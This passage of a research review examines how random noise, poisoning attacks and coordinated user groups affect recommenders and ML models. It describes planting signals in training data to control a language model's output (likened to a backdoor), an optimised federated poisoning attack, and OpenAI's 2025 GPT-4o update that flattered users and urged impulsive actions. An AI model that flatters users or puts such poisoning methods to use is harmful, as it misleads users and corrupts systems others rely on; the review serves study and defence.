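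*Eval4DiRec* warns that the advantage of diffusion models may not carry over to real platforms, because artificial noise differs from accidental clicks, logging errors and the effects of what users happened to see. It also cites a reproducibility study by Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2026), who could fully reproduce only a minority of the published results for nine diffusion recommenders and found that well-tuned simpler methods often did better.

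In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested higher noise levels, from 20% to 80%, on items with few recorded interactions. They used two Amazon datasets, one on sports goods and one on baby products. They paired each of two standard models, NeuMF (a neural form of matrix factorisation) and LightGCN (which spreads information through the network of users and items), with four methods meant to cope with noise or new items. Accuracy on items with few interactions generally declined as noise increased, whichever method they used. Both this study and *Eval4DiRec* show the declines only as curves, without giving numbers.

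Accuracy on little-known products was very low even before any noise was added. Plain LightGCN placed 5.9% of the hidden well-known baby products in the top 20, but only 0.14% of the hidden little-known ones. A random list of 20 from the catalogue's 7,050 products would include any given product 0.28% of the time, so the model did worse than chance on little-known products, presumably because it ranked well-known ones first. The best method in the study scored between 0.30% and 0.39% on little-known products, so random noise could at most remove a small advantage over guessing.

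No platform is likely to receive as much random input as these experiments used. The short-video service Kuaishou, where many of the study's researchers work, records tens of billions of views and other interactions a day. If the figure is 20 billion, it would take another 5 billion random interactions to make up 20% of one day's data, or 100 from each of 50 million people. A million people making 100 random clicks each would contribute about 0.5%. People who all choose the same item, as when a group adds one song to many playlists, need far fewer actions to have a visible effect.

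Ordinary mistakes may already make up much more than half a percent of a platform's data. But the data that experimenters treat as clean also contains these mistakes, so their tests measure the effect of adding more noise, not the effect of all the noise a platform has.

### Steady scores and shifting lists

Oh and colleagues found that deleting a single interaction from the training data reordered many users' recommendation lists but barely changed average accuracy. The scores in *Eval4DiRec* help explain how this can happen. In its processed MovieLens data, each user has about 40 films, and the researchers hide a fifth of them, about eight, for testing. LightGCN's recall in the top 20 is 12.3%, so an average list of 20 contains about one of the eight hidden films. The other 19 films could all change without affecting recall, as long as no other hidden film entered the list.

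Very small changes in predicted ratings can move a film into a recommendation list. Suppose a user's predicted ratings for the 3,404 films in Lam and Riedl's data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a star. The film ranked 66th is then only 0.1 stars below the film ranked 40th. This is probably why RandomBots more than tripled the 22 films' appearances in top-40 lists while raising their item-based predictions by only 0.07 stars.

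A recommendation list can change without getting worse. If two films suit a user equally well, replacing one with the other does her no harm, though it matters to whoever made the film that dropped out. The accuracy scores count only items that users had chosen in the past, so a replacement counts as a miss even if the user would have liked it just as much.

### New items and near neighbours

Random input does the most damage where there is little honest data, most clearly with new items. When Lam and Riedl used 100 AverageBots to promote the 22 films with the user-based method, films with few real ratings were easy to push up. The number of real ratings explained 87% of the variation in how much a film's presence in top-40 lists changed. The average change in predicted rating did not depend much on the number of ratings. Disagreement among people about a film had no clear effect on either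 measure.

New items may also receive more misleading feedback. Chen and colleagues studied videos on Kuaishou, counting a video as new if it was at most a day old and had fewer than 50,000 views. They found that 37.7% more new videos fell in the top tenth of a clickbait score than in the bottom tenth. In a million viewing sessions, new videos' share of the last three positions was 28.3% higher than their share of the first three. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who turn out not to be interested, and people who would have been interested may never notice a video in a low position.

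These figures show that conditions favour errors on new videos, but not how many errors occur. Each kind of error also tends to go in one direction for a given video, so a larger audience would not cancel it out. The first few hundred views may determine whether the system keeps showing the video.

Random ratings and clicks affect recommendations more for people with unusual tastes, as they do for new items. A fan of mainstream comedies has thousands of close neighbours, so one random profile among them makes no noticeable difference. Someone who likes silent westerns may have only five, and if one of those neighbours fills their profile with random choices, the system loses a fifth of its useful evidence.

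In *Strategic Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues studied people who want to leave a service but hide their tastes under misleading ratings instead of deleting their accounts. They used MovieLens data to examine the effect on these users' neighbours. They looked for users whose ratings surged on one or two days, with a sharp change of taste that did not fit the rest of the profile. They removed about 1,500 suspect ratings, which was 1.5% of a dataset with 610 users and 0.15% of one with 6,040, and compared the recommendations before and after. As a control, they removed the same number of ratings from users who had shown no such behaviour.

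| | Suspect ratings removed | Ordinary ratings removed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any overall accuracy measure | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Largest change in an individual user's error, smaller dataset | 22% | 1.8% |
| Largest change in an individual user's error, larger dataset | 15% | 1.4% |

In the smaller dataset, the largest individual changes were a 22% rise in one user's error and a 22% fall in another's, but the average change over all users was only 0.2%. After the removal, five of the top ten films were new for the most affected neighbour of a suspect user in the smaller dataset, and six were new for the most affected neighbour in the larger one. One of these neighbours' top ten changed from mostly dramas, romances and comedies to mysteries and adventures.

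The control makes it unlikely that removing any 1,500 ratings would have had the same effect, but it does not prove that the suspect ratings were false. Al Jurdi and colleagues inferred the motive from the pattern of activity and could not ask the users, some of whom may have had free time and a new interest. In the larger dataset, removing the suspect ratings made overall predictions slightly worse, which would be odd if the ratings were pure noise. The study also covers very few suspect profiles and only a user-based method, which is more sensitive to a single odd profile than a factor model is.

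### Random noise and a tailored attack

Early fake profiles such as RandomBots followed fixed rules, so defenders learned to recognise them. The survey of poisoning attacks by Wang and colleagues describes how later attackers tailored their input to the target system. Tailoring makes the clearest difference in federated recommendation, where each user's device keeps its own data, computes an update to the shared model, and sends only that update to a server.

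In *Untargeted Attack Against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings*, Yu, Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who controlled 1% of the devices and aimed to make recommendations worse for everyone. They used two types of model and two datasets, a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users and a dataset of place check-ins by 29,858 users, and averaged five runs of each experiment. They measured the effect only on honest users, using two metrics for the accuracy of the top five recommendations.

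| What the attacker's devices do | Change in accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|
| Reverse the labels in their own data | gain of 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Send random (Gaussian) noise | between a gain of 0.2% and a loss of 0.8% |
| Label the items that suit the user best as disliked, and the worst as liked | loss of 5% to 7% |
| Send updates optimised to do damage (ClusterAttack) | loss of 30% to 41% |

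ClusterAttack makes the lists of numbers that describe different items more alike, so the model gives many items similar scores and ranks them poorly. It also keeps each update about as large as an honest user's, which makes the attack harder to detect. On MovieLens, it cut one model's hit rate from 10.8% to 6.5%.

The server used updates from 50 randomly chosen devices in each round, so a round on MovieLens included an average of 0.5 malicious devices. Random noise from so few devices mostly cancels from round to round, and honest updates correct what remains. A thousand random pushes of one unit each combine to about 32 units, compared with 1,000 if they all go the same way. ClusterAttack instead measures the model's state each time and keeps pushing towards the same kind of result.

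All four attacks were untargeted, since none promoted or demoted a particular item, but the harm ranged from nothing to a loss of two-fifths. Part of ClusterAttack's strength comes from the federated design, which lets a device send any update, whereas a person using an app can influence the model only through clicks. The attack in the table closest to that situation mislabels the best and worst items. It caused a loss of 5% to 7%, but the attacker has to know how the model scores items for each user, which participants who click at random do not know.

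## Groups of users who follow a common rule

Random clicks have little effect on a large recommender partly because they are uncoordinated. A collective is a group of users who change their own data according to a common rule to influence a system. Each member may add only one song to a playlist or one symbol to a résumé, so individual contributions can look as harmless as accidental clicks.

### How large a group has to be

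Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, model a platform that trains a classifier on its users' data. A share α of the users belong to the collective, so the platform trains on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data, and P* is the distribution of the members' data after they apply the rule. The mixture of the two is Huber's contamination model with α in place of ε, except that the members choose what the contamination looks like.

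In the simplest strategy, each member adds a signal to their data, such as an unusual symbol in a résumé, and attaches the label that the group wants. The group succeeds when the trained classifier gives that label to anyone's data once the signal is added, and S(α) is how often this happens. *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the guarantee for a classifier that always picks the most probable label:

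S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. The subtracted term is the number of non-members who carry the signal divided by the number of members. People whose data lack the signal do not affect this term, just as unrelated text does not dilute a backdoor. Guaranteeing a 90% success rate requires ten members for every non-member who carries the signal.

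| Share of ordinary data with the signal (ξ) | Group that guarantees 90% success | Members in a population of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 909,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 5 million |

Smaller groups may also succeed, because the guarantee covers the worst case. For each possible input that carries the signal, the proof compares how common it is among members and non-members. In the worst case, the non-members are concentrated on a tenth of these inputs and equal the members in number there. If the non-members are instead distributed over the inputs as the members are, the group prevails on all of them as soon as it outnumbers the non-members.

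The full version of the bound multiplies ξ by Δ, the largest gap in ordinary data with the signal between the probability of the leading label and that of the group's label. If the leading label never leads by more than 10 percentage points, Δ is 0.1, and the 9.1% in the table falls to 1%. The guarantee is weaker for a classifier that is not the best possible one. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in a 2024 revision.

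"Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning" tested its theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a small language model that tags each résumé with up to ten skills. When members of a group could change both text and labels, they controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of the dataset. Even then, the model included the target skill in its list but did not reliably rank it first.

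Hardt and colleagues then randomised some of the training labels. Even a small fraction of random labels greatly increased the text-only group's control over the top prediction, because the noise weakened the genuine patterns that competed with the group's own. Random noise may therefore make a system easier for an organised group to influence, even if it barely lowers average accuracy.

Planting a rare signal hardly affects aggregate behaviour, since few ordinary inputs contain it. A group can also try to change how the classifier treats everyone, for example by making it ignore the length of a video. For this goal, the guarantee is 1 − 2τ(1 − α)/α, where τ measures how much the feature changes the label probabilities on average. If τ is 0.01, a guarantee of 90% requires about 17% of all users to take part, although a smaller group might also succeed.

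### One song added to a thousand playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether fans could promote a new song by adding it to their playlists. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed. The model takes the start of a playlist and suggests songs to follow. They trained it on the Spotify Million Playlist Dataset, which contains playlists that US users made between 2010 and 2017. In each test, they added the same song once to each of between 10 and 20,000 randomly chosen playlists.

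Their main measure, amplification, is the share of held-out playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists that added it. A value of 1 means that the model recommends the song in proportion to its presence in the data. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Where members put the song | 0.02% of playlists (about 200) | 0.1% (about 1,000) | 0.2% (about 2,000) |
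|---|---|---|---|
| At the same early position in every playlist (best of five tried) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| At a random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Directly after the least popular song in the playlist | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

Every row has the same number of added songs, so the differences come from placement alone. With 1,000 playlists, random placement got the song recommended for about 0.3% of held-out playlists, while placement after rare songs got it recommended for about 1.6%. The results for random placement varied widely, with an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 4.5.

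A likely reason is that a new song has few competitors when it follows a rare one. If an obscure track appears in three other playlists, a song placed after it becomes one of about four known continuations, compared with about 10,000 after a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists. The model recommends only the highest-scoring songs, so a song just below the cutoff is not recommended, however many playlists contain it.

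Larger groups did better by placing the song just before songs popular among the members. Many of their changes then fell in similar contexts and reinforced one another. Amplification reached about 10 with 2% of the playlists.

Even the members who placed the song at random positions had agreed on which song to add. If 1,000 people each added a song chosen at random from the roughly 2.25 million in the data, any particular song would have about a 1 in 2,250 chance of being added even once. If they agree on the song, it gets 1,000 additions, and if they also agree on where to place it, it gets about five times as many recommendations as with random placement.

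The group's strategies had little effect on the recommender as a whole. Its accuracy scores hardly changed, and even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, the promoted song replaced a relevant one less than 15% of the time it appeared. The recommendations that other artists lost were spread across songs of all levels of popularity. In contexts the group targeted, about 80% of recommendations stayed the same whichever strategy the members used. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner attribute the other changes mainly to the instability that Oh and colleagues had found in recommendation lists.

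### Boosting what a recommender leaves out

Some users already try to influence what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change other users' feeds. The sample is small, and these users may have acted alone. But some groups do organise campaigns, such as those by book communities on TikTok to promote marginalised authors.

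Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in its users' ratings. Suppose 100 mainstream users each give a popular book a score of 1, and nine other users each give a niche book a score of 1. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which in this example is the square root of the number of users, so the popular pattern has a strength of 10 and the niche pattern 3. A recommender that ignores patterns weaker than 4 never learns the niche one and recommends the popular book to everyone.

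Now suppose 20 of the mainstream users also rate the niche book. If they each give it 0.5, the strength of the second pattern rises only to about 3.6, and the recommendations stay the same. If they give it 0.8, the strength rises to about 4.3. The recommender then learns both patterns and recommends the niche book to the nine people who want it, while the mainstream users still get the popular book. If they give it more than 1, the 20 participants start getting the niche book too. Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a range of scores exists under certain conditions, and give an algorithm for finding a suitable score.

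The platform can gain as well. If it values accurate recommendations, it benefits because nine people get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. If it values engagement, measured as total interaction, it benefits because the participants interact more. This second gain is almost automatic, since extra ratings count as engagement whatever their purpose. A group that promoted a book nobody wanted could raise engagement too, while making recommendations worse.

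Fedorova and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to recommend young-adult books using data from the review site Goodreads. In the simulated campaign, 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books added a niche book and older books by niche authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the niche readers the campaign meant to help, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This result supports the theory, but few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers.

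### Mistakes and rival groups

Real members sometimes misread instructions. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong symbol or putting the right one in the wrong place. In some settings, enough mistakes cut success from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% noise did better than one with 0.5% of the data and 40% noise.

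If these noise figures are the shares of members who made mistakes, the larger group had more members who followed the rule correctly (0.3% of the data, compared with 0.225% for the smaller group). Its careless members therefore seem to have done harm. The theory in *Sync or Sink* allows for this, because members who use the right signal with the wrong label compete with their own group, while those who plant a completely different signal add nothing.

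A second group can cause similar trouble. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups plant symbols in the same set of résumés. A group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could succeed only nearly 25% of the time when both acted. Both groups lost some success when they used the same symbol for different labels, but groups also clashed when they used different symbols for different labels. Neither symbol appeared elsewhere in the data, and the software that cuts text into tokens treated the two as identical. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed.

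A second experiment used a MovieLens dataset and a matrix factorisation model. Each group had 10, 20 or 50 members, who changed their ratings of ten chosen films to the highest or lowest score. Two groups helped each other when both promoted films or both demoted them. When one promoted and the other demoted, each made the other less effective, even though the researchers had formed the groups around the most dissimilar sets of users. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

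Opposed groups can partly cancel each other out, but much less reliably than random clicks do, because the result depends on how many people each group recruits and on details of the model that neither group can see. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) develops a theory of how the groups' sizes and the alignment of their aims interact.

### Leaving instead of adding

Users can also act together by withholding their data. Hardt and colleagues cite earlier work by Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) on the effectiveness of such "data strikes" and offer their own model as a theory of such strategies, but the formula for planted signals does not apply to users who leave. If the strikers are a random sample of users, the remaining data have the same distribution as before, so the platform loses only precision, and would lose nothing if it had unlimited data.

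The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how large a strike would have to be to affect a language model. With the same illustrative values as before (a data term of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.3), losing a random 10% of the text raises the loss by about 0.016, losing 30% raises it by about 0.06, and losing half raises it by about 0.12. An experiment with five runs per group can reliably detect a change of about 0.015, so careful researchers would notice only after losing roughly a tenth of the data, and users only after considerably more was lost. In the *Eval4DiRec* tests, recommenders also became less accurate when they lost real interactions.

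A strike does more damage to recommendations on particular subjects if the people who leave have something in common. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 10 million users like silent westerns, and 500 of them leave together. The platform loses 0.005% of its users but roughly half its evidence about who enjoys these films. Average accuracy would hardly change, and most of the harm would fall on the 500 fans who stayed.

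Stopping new contributions also has a different effect from removing old ones. A recommender that needs fresh clicks gets worse soon after people leave, but a language model still reflects their old posts until its developers retrain it.

### From simulated groups to live platforms

All of these experiments changed stored datasets, with members who did as the researchers' rule required, apart from the mistakes added on purpose. A live group first has to recruit people. Hardt and colleagues use a standard economic model in which joining costs c and non-members still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile for a self-interested person only if

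S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If complete success is worth 1, the effort of joining is equivalent to losing 0.1, and non-members get half the benefit, people will join once the group's success rate passes 20%. If non-members get 95% of the benefit, the required rate is 200%, so nobody joins out of self-interest. Promoting a song is close to the second case, because a fan gains as much from the artist's success whether or not they took part. Such a campaign depends on loyalty or on making participation almost effortless.

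*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives tighter guarantees than Hardt and colleagues did and suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collectives. But to make up the same share of users on a larger platform, a collective must recruit and coordinate more people.

A rare signal lets a small group succeed, but it also makes the group easier to find. If 100 résumés share a symbol that appears in no others, a simple count will reveal them. One extra song in a playlist is harder to distinguish from ordinary enthusiasm. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner left the platform's possible defences to later work.

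Some training methods weaken collectives without identifying them. Differentially private training, which protects individuals' data, caps how far each example can push the parameters and then adds random noise. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found, in theory and in experiments on several datasets, that this reduces a collective's influence.

Hardt and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, a group can move a whole model to particular parameters with a share of g₀/(g₀ + g*), where g₀ is the strength with which ordinary data push back on average and g* is the strength of the members' push. If g₀ is 1 and g* is 99, that share is 1%. If a cap reduces g* to 4 and leaves g₀ unchanged, the share rises to 20%.

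Both kinds of campaign also have more effect when the model trains for longer. In the playlist experiment, placing the song after rare ones gave an amplification of 0.02 after one pass through the data and 16.4 after all 18. Hardt and colleagues also found that groups had less success when the résumé model trained for fewer passes. A platform could resist both kinds of campaign by training less, but its model would be worse at its ordinary task.

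On a live service, an added song does not affect the trained parameters until the next training run, and its influence can last only while it stays in the playlists or the platform keeps using the old data. Listeners may also skip the song, which would give the platform evidence against it that the experiment did not include. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also drew their members at random from all users, whereas an artist's real fans probably have similar playlists.

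Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also assumed that each member controls one playlist. As few as 60 playlists were enough for an amplification of up to 25, and one person could own that many. They warn that individuals with many playlists could use the same methods for their own ends, and that already popular artists could use them to gain more exposure.

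## How systems amplify small early differences and their own output

The playlist experiments ended after one round of training. On a live service, the trained model chooses what listeners hear next, and their plays become training data for the next model. A song with a lucky early lead can then gain more plays because of that lead. The dilution argument assumes there are no loops of this kind, since its third premise is that the system does not amplify whatever noise remains.

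### Eight copies of one music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. A fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero and were accurate.

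The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, with 7,192 people, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds that column was sorted by number of downloads. Each world had about 700 participants.

Worlds this small would differ by chance even if nobody saw the download counts. A world in the first run recorded about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. To measure this chance variation, the researchers repeatedly split the group without counts into random halves of about 700 people and compared them, much as one would compare clean models trained with different seeds. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between these halves, so the visible counts had amplified chance differences. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in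 the group without counts. Both effects were larger in the run with the sorted list.

That comparison between runs is less reliable than the comparison within each run, because both the layout and the participants changed. The share of participants who were female rose from 36% to 74%, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in recruitment had much effect.

Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the group without counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. People downloaded about as many songs with counts as without, averaging 1.2 and 1.1 respectively in the first run and 1.4 and 1.5 in the second. An operator who watched only downloads per visitor would therefore have missed that the eight worlds had different hits.

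### One random vote

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment that added noise on purpose. For five months, the researchers gave randomly chosen new comments on a news site one up-vote or one down-vote as soon as the comments appeared. The sample contained 101,281 comments, most of them untouched controls. The researchers added 4,049 up-votes and 1,942 down-votes, according to a press report in Observatório da Imprensa.

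The next reader of an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to vote it up than the next reader of an untouched one, and up-voted comments had final scores 25% higher on average. A down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run (Taylor 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

This asymmetry can keep random votes from cancelling out. Suppose a site receives equal numbers of accidental up-votes and down-votes, scattered at random over new comments. The votes add up to zero. But if readers' reactions to each up-vote raise a comment's final score by 25%, and their reactions to each down-vote leave it unchanged, the affected comments end up with scores 12.5% higher on average.

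Dilution still limits the effect on the whole site. The up-voted comments made up 4% of the sample, so a 25% increase in their scores would raise the average score of all comments by about 1%.

The direction also depends on the site and the subject. MIT News reports that positive herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. The sociologist Duncan Watts, one of the designers of the music market, asked whether users' general habit of voting up on this site explained the asymmetry. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) partly supports his doubt. In two later experiments with random votes, up-votes raised the final scores of posts by 11% but had no effect on comments, while down-votes lowered the scores of posts by 5% and comments by 37%. On those figures, equal numbers of random up-votes and down-votes would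 raise the scores of posts by about 3% and lower those of comments by about 19%.

### How a false lead shrinks

Popularity feedback does not always preserve an error. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) gives a condition for an accidental lead to last. If most people would choose option B over option A without knowing what others had chosen, A keeps an accidental lead only if the next person chooses A with a probability at least as high as A's share of past choices. When A has 95% of past choices but the next person has only a 55% chance of choosing it, the lead shrinks, and the person after that sees weaker evidence for A.

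A simple model shows how long the correction takes. Let q be the share of people who would choose A without any information, s its share of the choices so far, and w the weight that people give to popularity. The next person chooses A with probability

(1 − w)q + ws

In van de Rijt's example, q is 15% and w is 0.5. As the total number of choices n grows, the gap between s and q shrinks in proportion to

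n^−(1 − w)

With w at 0.5, the number of choices must grow fourfold to halve the gap. With w at 0.9, it must grow about 1,000-fold, so a lead built on the first 100 choices would still be half its original size after 100,000. The gap eventually closes unless w = 1, where people simply copy. A process that corrects itself in theory can therefore still leave an error in place for longer than a song or a news story stays current.

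In practice, people seem to copy less than that. Van de Rijt asked 5,068 online workers to choose between two options in seven cases, including wallpapers, pieces of music and environmental proposals. Without popularity counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. He showed another group false starting counts that gave this option about 93% of the votes and a lead of more than 90 votes. The first 100 people who saw these counts chose it about half the time. The better-liked option eventually took the lead in all seven cases, and in most of them the false counts made little difference to the overall percentage who chose each option.

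Van de Rijt also reanalysed the music market. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the ranking of songs in each half matched the ranking in the group without counts. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The benchmark is a random sample of similar size from the group without counts, and the figures for the worlds are averages over all eight.

| | Earlier downloads | Later downloads |
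|---|---|---|
| Random grid, with counts | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Benchmark for the grid | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Sorted list, with counts | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Benchmark for the list | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The later choices matched quality almost as well as independent choices did with the grid. With the sorted list, a clear gap remained, and the match got worse in one world. Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was close to complete in both runs, but this conclusion is more convincing for the grid.

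Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a harsher test in *Leading the Herd Astray* by inverting the popularity ranking of a similar market. In two worlds, the most downloaded song swapped positions and displayed download counts with the least downloaded, the second most with the second least, and so on. Van de Rijt examined the 20 swapped pairs in which the worse song had gained from the inversion and found that its advantage shrank in every pair. Among the later participants, the song moved from first place to last caught up with the song that replaced it in one world (75 downloads to 74) and overtook it in the other (99 to 58).

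These findings are compatible with those of Salganik and colleagues. Visible counts can exaggerate the success of good songs, and make it hard to predict how successful they become, without putting bad songs permanently above them. Counts can also help people find good songs. The typical participant listened to only one of the 48 songs, so early visitors missed most of the best ones, and later visitors could use the counts to decide what to try.

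### How an early lead becomes permanent

People can correct a false lead only if they see the alternative. In a further test, van de Rijt showed each person the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked A, the system recorded another choice of A automatically. At a popularity of 93%, only 13% of people get a real choice. If those people choose A with probability c, its next share is

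s² + 2s(1 − s)c

which exceeds s whenever c is above one half. In two of the seven cases, more than half of those with a real choice picked the option that most people had rejected in the group without counts, and its false lead became permanent. Counts alone had not produced this result in any case.

A ranked list also controls what people see, although less strictly. Suppose a service lists two songs, A and B, and puts the one with more clicks on top. If the order were random, A would get 45% of clicks and B 55%. The top place adds 10 percentage points to either song's share, so A gets 55% on top and 35% below B.

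Once A has a large enough lead, it gets more than half of the new clicks and its lead grows. The same happens when B is ahead, but B's advantage is larger because people like it more. The early clicks determine which song stays on top. The table gives the chance that A, the song people like less, stays there permanently. Each random click is equally likely to fall on either song.

| Clicks recorded before the songs go on the list | Chance that A stays on top |
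|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 100 random clicks | 39% |
| 10,000 random clicks | 49% |
| 10 clicks, all for A | 90% |

The random clicks favour neither song on average, but they usually leave one ahead by chance. The typical lead is about 10 after 100 clicks and about 100 after 10,000. Such a lead is enough to decide the outcome, even if a billion people use the list afterwards. Untargeted noise has almost removed the better song's advantage, and later data cannot dilute the error because the ranking affects those data.

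The damage to listeners is limited, however, because songs can get stuck in the wrong order only if their appeal is close enough for the top place to reverse it. A song that would get only 35% of clicks in random order would get 45% on top, so it would lose its lead. When songs do get stuck, the musicians may lose most of their audience.

Randomising the order for some viewers breaks the feedback loop. If the service ranks the two songs only by clicks from randomly ordered lists, A gets 45% of those clicks whatever its current position. After about 400 such clicks, B is ahead about 98% of the time. If a tenth of viewers see a random order, the service will have those 400 clicks by the time it has collected about 4,000 in total, though those viewers see a slightly worse list. Hiding the counts also weakens the feedback, as does estimating how many clicks each position attracts and correcting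 for it, although an error in the estimated correction would leave some of the feedback in place.

A small initial signal can have a large effect without changing the final outcome. Van de Rijt and colleagues randomly assigned new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to receive no donations, one or four. Projects that received four attracted about eight times as many further donations as those that received none. But their advantage over projects that received one was much smaller and not statistically significant, and the extra donations did not noticeably change how many projects reached their funding goal.

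### Thumbs up for flattery

Chatbots can learn from user feedback too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' ratings contributed.

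OpenAI trains the model to give replies that score highly on several reward signals, and the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People who press those buttons do not coordinate, and few are likely to intend to change how the model talks to everyone else. But they sometimes prefer agreeable replies, which biases their ratings in the same direction, and collecting more ratings would not remove that bias.

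Training can enlarge even a small lean. Suppose a model can answer a question candidly or flatteringly, and flatters 20% of the time. A standard version of this training rewards high scores and penalises departures from the starting model. Its ideal result multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by

e^(δ/β)

where δ is the flattering reply's advantage in reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If flattery raises approval by 2 percentage points, so that δ is 0.02, and β is 0.01, the odds rise 7.4-fold and the model flatters 65% of the time. Making a fifth of the ratings random would reduce δ only to 0.016, and the model would still flatter 55% of the time. OpenAI has not published the real values, so this example illustrates the mechanism and not the size of its effect in GPT-4o.

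The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change, including the use of the buttons, had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each might have contributed to the problem when combined with the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, remembering earlier conversations made the flattery worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

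In the same example, adding the thumbs signal and reducing the weight of the primary signal can together increase flattery, even though neither change would do so alone. Suppose the primary signal scores the flattering reply 0.03 lower. With the thumbs signal added, the net advantage is −0.01, and flattery falls from 20% to 8%. If the weight of the primary signal is also cut to a third, the net advantage becomes +0.01 and flattery rises to 40%. Without the thumbs signal, the same cut would still leave flattery at a disadvantage.

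The flaw got through several checks. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial had gone well. Such trials judged models by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they shared some of the bias that training had introduced.

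OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would test for sycophancy before releases, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and add an optional testing phase for some updates. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

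This is the clearest case in which ordinary, uncoordinated input seems to have helped change a major system's overall behaviour. There is stronger evidence that the behaviour changed than that user input helped cause it. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from it.

### Models trained on model output

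Text generated by a language model can end up in the training data of later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. The models got worse over the generations and began to lose the rarer features of the original data. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each generation's training data.

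Random sampling is enough to start this process. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text, and a model generates 1,000 words for its successor. There is about a 37% chance that the word never appears. A successor that learns only from this sample has no evidence that the word exists, and no later generation can recover it. If the word appears twice, the successor uses it too often, but a later sample may still omit it. Sampling can make a word more or less frequent, but only its disappearance is permanent, so the vocabulary shrinks.

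The same thing happens to the spread of a set of numbers. If each generation fits a bell curve to n numbers drawn from the previous curve, using the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance after t generations is the original variance times

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is 37% of the original. Larger samples slow the loss but do not stop it.

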